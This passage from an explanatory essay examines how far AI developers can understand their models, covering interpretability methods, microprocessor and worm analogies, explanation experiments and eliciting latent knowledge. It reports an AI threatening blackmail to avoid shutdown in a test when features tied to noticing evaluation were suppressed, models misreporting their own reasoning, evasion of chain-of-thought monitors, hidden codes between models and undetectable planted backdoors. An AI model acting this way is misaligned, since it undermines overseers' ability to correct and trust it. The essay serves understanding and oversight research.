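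If the aliens landed and were willing to talk, she could make many more observations. She could point at things, ask what they were called and see what happened when she used the words herself. We could also test for cognitive closure. If people and aliens worked together for generations, and the aliens kept making correct predictions that no human could learn to make or explain, the case for a permanent limit would be much stronger than it is today.

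## Which limits apply to an AI whose workings can be inspected?

The developers of an AI system can explain only a small part of what it does, even though they have access and observations that an observer of extraterrestrials would lack. They can read every number inside the system, copy the system, return it to an earlier state, change one part and run it again. They can also ask it millions of questions a day. Seeing too little of a mind is therefore not the only reason it can be hard to understand.

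### An exact copy on a disk drive

A language model is a long calculation that uses a fixed set of numbers called parameters, which its developers set by training it on text. The calculation turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral announced in October 2026, has one trillion parameters. Mistral lists the model as open-weight, so outsiders can get the parameters too. At two bytes each, they take up two terabytes, which fit on one ordinary disk drive. The observer of the three responders could store 62 copies, but someone reading one parameter a second without stopping would need about 32,000 years to read them all.

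Running the model by hand would take even longer. Each token needs roughly two steps of arithmetic for each parameter used, so at one step a second, a token that used every parameter would take about 63,000 years. Large 4 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the real figure is lower, but still too long for a person. Computers in a data centre can produce many tokens a second.

Developers can find out what an AI system will write in a particular situation by running a copy of it, which serves as an exact model. If they fix the random choices and the order of the arithmetic, they get the same text every time. With two copies in the same state, they can also compare how the system reacts to an unexpected event with how it reacts to hearing about that event beforehand.

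The copy is less useful for questions about every possible situation. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens, and Large 4 accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. The developers' tests could therefore miss a rare and dangerous response, like the code of the combination lock.

Even an observer with white-box access, who can read all of a system's parameters, may be unable to learn some of its behaviour. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor in a system that sorts inputs into classes. Anyone with the secret key could slightly alter an input to get the classification they wanted. For one training method, they proved that nobody without the key could efficiently tell the altered system from an honest one, even with all its parameters and training data. The proof relies on an unproven assumption,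 like the one behind the keyed responder. Such a backdoor also has to be planted deliberately, and nobody has shown that ordinary training hides behaviour this well.

For most purposes, developers lack a description of the system that is short enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to explain its behaviour. The system is un-modelable for a person without a computer if no such description exists, and unlearnable in that respect if one exists but nobody can find it. Nobody knows which is true of today's large language models.

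### A microprocessor and a worm

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much neuroscience methods could reveal about a device engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and video games, and recorded all 3,510 transistors while it played *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then analysed the recordings as if the chip were a brain.

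Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording tried this on a chip by removing its transistors one at a time, and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games it ran. These transistors perform basic operations that only one game happens to need, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might. The activity of other transistors rose and fell with the brightness of the screen, although they had no special role in controlling it. The methods found real patterns but didn't show how the chip processes information.

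Engineers can explain the chip briefly, without listing its transistors. Some transistors store numbers, others add them, and others decode the next instruction. Jonas and Kording had complete data, but the methods they tried didn't lead to this short, useful description. The developers of a language model are in a worse position, because training set its parameters and no engineer has a plan showing what they are for.

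The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, but they still can't predict everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons are connected, but not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the map suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect neurons they aren't connected to.

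In 2024 researchers in Beijing published a simulation of part of the worm's nervous system in a simulated body that wriggled towards food. Since they couldn't measure all the connection strengths, they adjusted them until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulation behaves like a worm in some ways, but it isn't a copy of any particular worm.

The worm is weak evidence that a complete description of a brain doesn't help us understand it, because biologists never had a complete description of the worm's brain. AI developers have the measurements that worm biologists are missing, so the chip is the better comparison for AI.

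### How much can researchers explain?

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a long list of numbers called activations. Each number usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers try to rewrite the list as a combination of a few "features" that are easier to interpret, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge or one for mistakes in computer code.

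In 2024, researchers at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the middle of its Claude 3 Sonnet model. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 the same year. When its researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from the features, the model predicted only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so what the features leave out matters a good deal to its performance.

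Features show what information is present but not how the model uses it. In 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another and the model's answer to a particular prompt. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph showed that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

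The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a graph could take several hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, a person working full-time could study about 600 prompts a year and get perhaps 150 satisfying explanations. Even those would be partial, because the graphs describe a simplified substitute that doesn't always give the same answer as the model.

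Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a cheaper approach. They looked for activations that make a model more likely to use a given word, either immediately or later. Let h be the activations at one layer and h_final the activations from which the model chooses its next token. The researchers calculated

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

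over a thousand prompts. This measures how a small change in h typically changes what comes out at the end, at the same token or a later one. Multiplying the current activations by J gives a list of words that the model is, in a sense, ready to use. The researchers call the part of the activations that this method describes the J-space.

The words in the J-space often include steps the model never writes down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the J-space partway through the calculation, and Claude answered "8". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the answer depends on the pattern.

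About 25 of these word patterns are active at a time, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. But they affect some tasks more than that share suggests. Gurnee and colleagues split the patterns for various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which made up 6 or 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part for another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the outside part did so in 5%.

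When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed at questions that needed several silent steps of reasoning. Another test shows how much processing happens outside the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

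The method finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token, so "prompt injection" (hidden text meant to manipulate a model) shows up as two separate words. It also finds little in the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't rule out that it misses something there. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the results come from Anthropic's own models.

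None of these percentages measures how much of a language model researchers understand. A description could account for 99% of the variation in the activations but leave out the one pattern that leads to a lie, or account for only 10% and still correctly explain a particular answer.

### Understanding that shortens a proof

One way to measure understanding is by how much work it saves. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on small networks trained to find the largest number in a list. Suppose each list has four numbers between 0 and 63. Anyone can prove how accurate the network is by testing all 64^4 lists, or about 16.8 million, without knowing how it works. Someone who knows how it compares the numbers can instead check the parts that do the comparing, and prove that it will be right on most lists without running them all.

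Gross and his colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof and tried them on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, but they usually guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network had. Proofs based on more faithful explanations of the network gave better guarantees.

The main difficulty was that small errors add up. If an explanation ignores a thousand small effects, each of which could change the result by up to 1%, a proof has to allow for all of them acting in the same direction, for a total of 1,000%. If the effects were random and independent, they would mostly cancel out and typically add up to about 30%. So researchers may have an explanation that works well in practice but be unable to prove anything useful with it. The problem is likely to be much worse in a model with a trillion parameters than in a network that compares four numbers.

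### When a model writes down its reasoning

Developers can also read the chain of thought, the notes in ordinary language that many language models write before they answer. For long problems, the model may depend on these notes. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Claude did much better on school mathematics problems if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They think writing the steps down left it with less to keep track of internally. So the notes can be a useful record of the reasoning as long as the model still needs to write it down.

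That record may be getting less reliable. In September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability" from previous models, which means it is harder to tell from Astra's notes what it is doing. The decrease from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was significant for most lengths of output.

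OpenAI says that models like Astra could evade the systems that monitor their notes, but this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the models to try. It found no sign that Astra hid reasoning in innocent-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall. A model can therefore become better behaved while becoming harder to check, though this also makes the improvement harder to confirm.

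Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can put the same information through some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Several safety experts told the magazine they were alarmed because they feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until models did all their reasoning without writing it out. They didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. If models stopped writing out their reasoning, developers would still have every number in the calculation, but they would have to interpret the numbers instead of reading sentences.

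Inspecting a model's workings can reveal things that its writing doesn't. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never tried to blackmail him. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed patterns like these, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. The test would have reassured a developer too much if they had watched only the model's behaviour. As with the poker player, a mind that can tell what its observer is doing may act differently, but white-box access can let the observer notice.

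### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Even a correct explanation doesn't help a person who can't follow it. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a computer could teach people a game it had learned to win. The game was noughts and crosses, disguised so that people couldn't just use what they already knew. Players took turns claiming territories on three islands, and a player won by claiming a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

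The program's explanation of its strategy used "pairs", meaning two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. To win in two moves, a player should leave the opponent with no pairs and make two at once, because the opponent can block only one. To win in three moves, the player should make one pair, let the opponent block it, and then make two pairs.

In the main experiment, 58 online participants with average starting scores practised on sample positions. All of them saw the correct moves, and half also saw the program's explanations. Afterwards, that half did better than the others at finding wins in two moves (p = 0.028). But the explanations, although correct, lowered their scores on wins in three moves to below what they had been before the training (p = 0.005).

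Ai and colleagues suggest that a helpful explanation has to fall within a "cognitive window". It must be short enough to learn, and applying it must take less effort than working out the answer directly. This would explain why the explanations didn't help with wins in one move, which people can simply see. For length, the researchers estimate how many rules of the same kind a learner might have to consider. With m templates for rules, p basic concepts and at most j conditions in each of n clauses, there are up to

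m^n × p^((1+j)n)

possibilities. In this game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so the formula simplifies to 32^n. That gives about a thousand possibilities for two clauses, a million for four and 34 billion for seven, which is the length of the rule for winning in three moves.

Ai and colleagues used participants' descriptions of their strategies to put the limit at about two clauses for the online group and four for a group of students. We shouldn't rely on these figures, because the researchers estimated them from the same experiments they were trying to explain, and only 13 students took part. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. But the experiment shows that more information can leave a person with less understanding, perhaps because she remembers only part of a rule and applies it wrongly.

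The size of the window must also depend on what a person already knows. The idea of a pair lets a player replace several lines of explanation with one word, and experts have thousands of such ideas. In 2025 Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues reported trying to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. They looked for patterns in its activations linked to its choice of moves. They kept the ones that helped another network learn to choose the same moves and that didn't already seem to appear in human games.

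Four grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas. They then studied similar positions along with the moves AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried some new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. With only four players, some of the improvement could be due to practice or luck. The researchers had also selected ideas that another network could learn, so the experiment doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could never learn. It does show that experts can learn some ideas from a program far stronger than any human player. Like the rat that follows the lamps, a grandmaster may have learned to find a move without being able to say exactly why it works.

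The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the concepts of advanced AI systems will remain familiar in some areas and become strange in others. The best way to recognise a dog may be to look for the features people look for, so a better system might have much the same concept of a dog as ours. But physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times since the ancient Greeks, and a system that was better at physics might replace them again. It might also invent concepts for particular tasks, as the inventors of chess invented the pawn. The essay offers no experiments, but it suggests that interpretability could work well on a system's everyday reasoning and fail on its most advanced work.

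### Are some decisions impossible to explain?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. He imagines a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. An explanation that includes all the facts and the network's parameters would be accurate, but the applicant couldn't understand it. One that mentions only the two most important facts would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

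But an explanation can leave out facts and still be completely accurate. Suppose the network adds up points and approves anyone whose total is above zero. An applicant gets six points for her income and savings, and the other 98 facts together could take away at most four. Then "your income and savings were enough to guarantee approval" is short and exactly true. If the other facts could take away seven points, the bank would have to say more. Such limits are much harder to establish in a real network, where the facts affect one another, but Gross and his colleagues were trying to establish them in their proofs.

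Yampolskiy also compares explaining a decision to compressing a file, since no method can shorten every file without losing information. This shows that some possible systems, like the table of coin tosses, have no short description, but not that trained networks are among them. Engineers can often store a network's parameters in four bits each instead of sixteen with little loss of quality, so not all the information in them is essential. Even at four bits each, a trillion parameters would take up half a terabyte, which is no easier for a person to read. Whether a trained network has a description short enough for people depends on what training produces, and can't be determined by counting possible files.

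He makes a similar argument about minds. A human brain has a limited number of possible states, so it can't have a different state for every state of a much larger mind. But understanding something doesn't require keeping track of all its details. For example, anyone can understand a counter with a million digits without being able to remember the number it shows.

Finally, Yampolskiy predicts that nobody will understand ideas that require an IQ above about 250, because no one has ever scored that high. But an IQ score ranks people against each other. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, which we would expect in about one person in 10^23. Far too few people have ever lived to establish what such a score would mean, so we can't use it to determine which ideas are too hard for people to understand.

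The evidence supports a more modest version of his view. Attribution graphs fail for most prompts, and the players of the island game were worse off with a correct explanation that was too long. He also warns that a system might give people a simple account that isn't true, as parents do when a child asks where babies come from. Anthropic found a harmless example in 2025. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method people are taught, adding the units and carrying the one. Its attribution graph instead showed two calculations happening side by side, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit.

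### Using one AI to explain another

People can't read a trillion parameters, so developers have begun to use AI systems to read them. Like a faster computer, these systems let developers analyse more than they otherwise could, but only if the developers can tell when the results are wrong.

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. They then gave each explanation back to GPT-4, had it predict when the neuron would be active, and compared its predictions with the neuron's real activity. Most explanations scored badly, and only about a thousand got at least 0.8 out of 1. The researchers didn't have to trust GPT-4's opinion of its own work to learn this. The main exception would be if the explaining model and the predicting model shared a code in which an innocent-looking description had a hidden meaning.

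Other tools are harder to check. Some can describe a model's activations in whole sentences, which covers many ideas that Gurnee's method misses because it gives only single words. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these tools need more resources and may give descriptions that have no basis in the activations. Developers can test some descriptions by changing the activations and seeing what happens, as they did with the spider and the ant. The test is the same whether a person or a machine first suggested that a pattern stood for "spider".

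Such tests won't help with everything developers want to know. Researchers who study "eliciting latent knowledge" try to train a translator that reports what an AI system knows. In their standard example, an AI guards a diamond, and the translator has to report whether the diamond is still there. An honest translator would use whatever the AI knows, but training could instead produce one that reports what a person watching the security cameras would believe. The two give the same answer whenever people can check, so training on those cases can't show developers which one they have. They differ only if a thief fools the cameras, which is when developers most need the right answer.

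As with the tea drinker, two explanations fit the same evidence but support different actions. The developers can look inside the translator, but it may be as hard to understand as the AI. They could ask another AI to inspect it, but would then have to decide whether to trust that AI.

Developers can avoid this problem if the tool produces something they can check completely, such as a formal proof. A simple program can verify each step, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and came from a system nobody understands. As with interactive proofs, developers still have to state exactly what they want proved, which is much easier for "this program never deletes a file" than for "this system never misleads its users".
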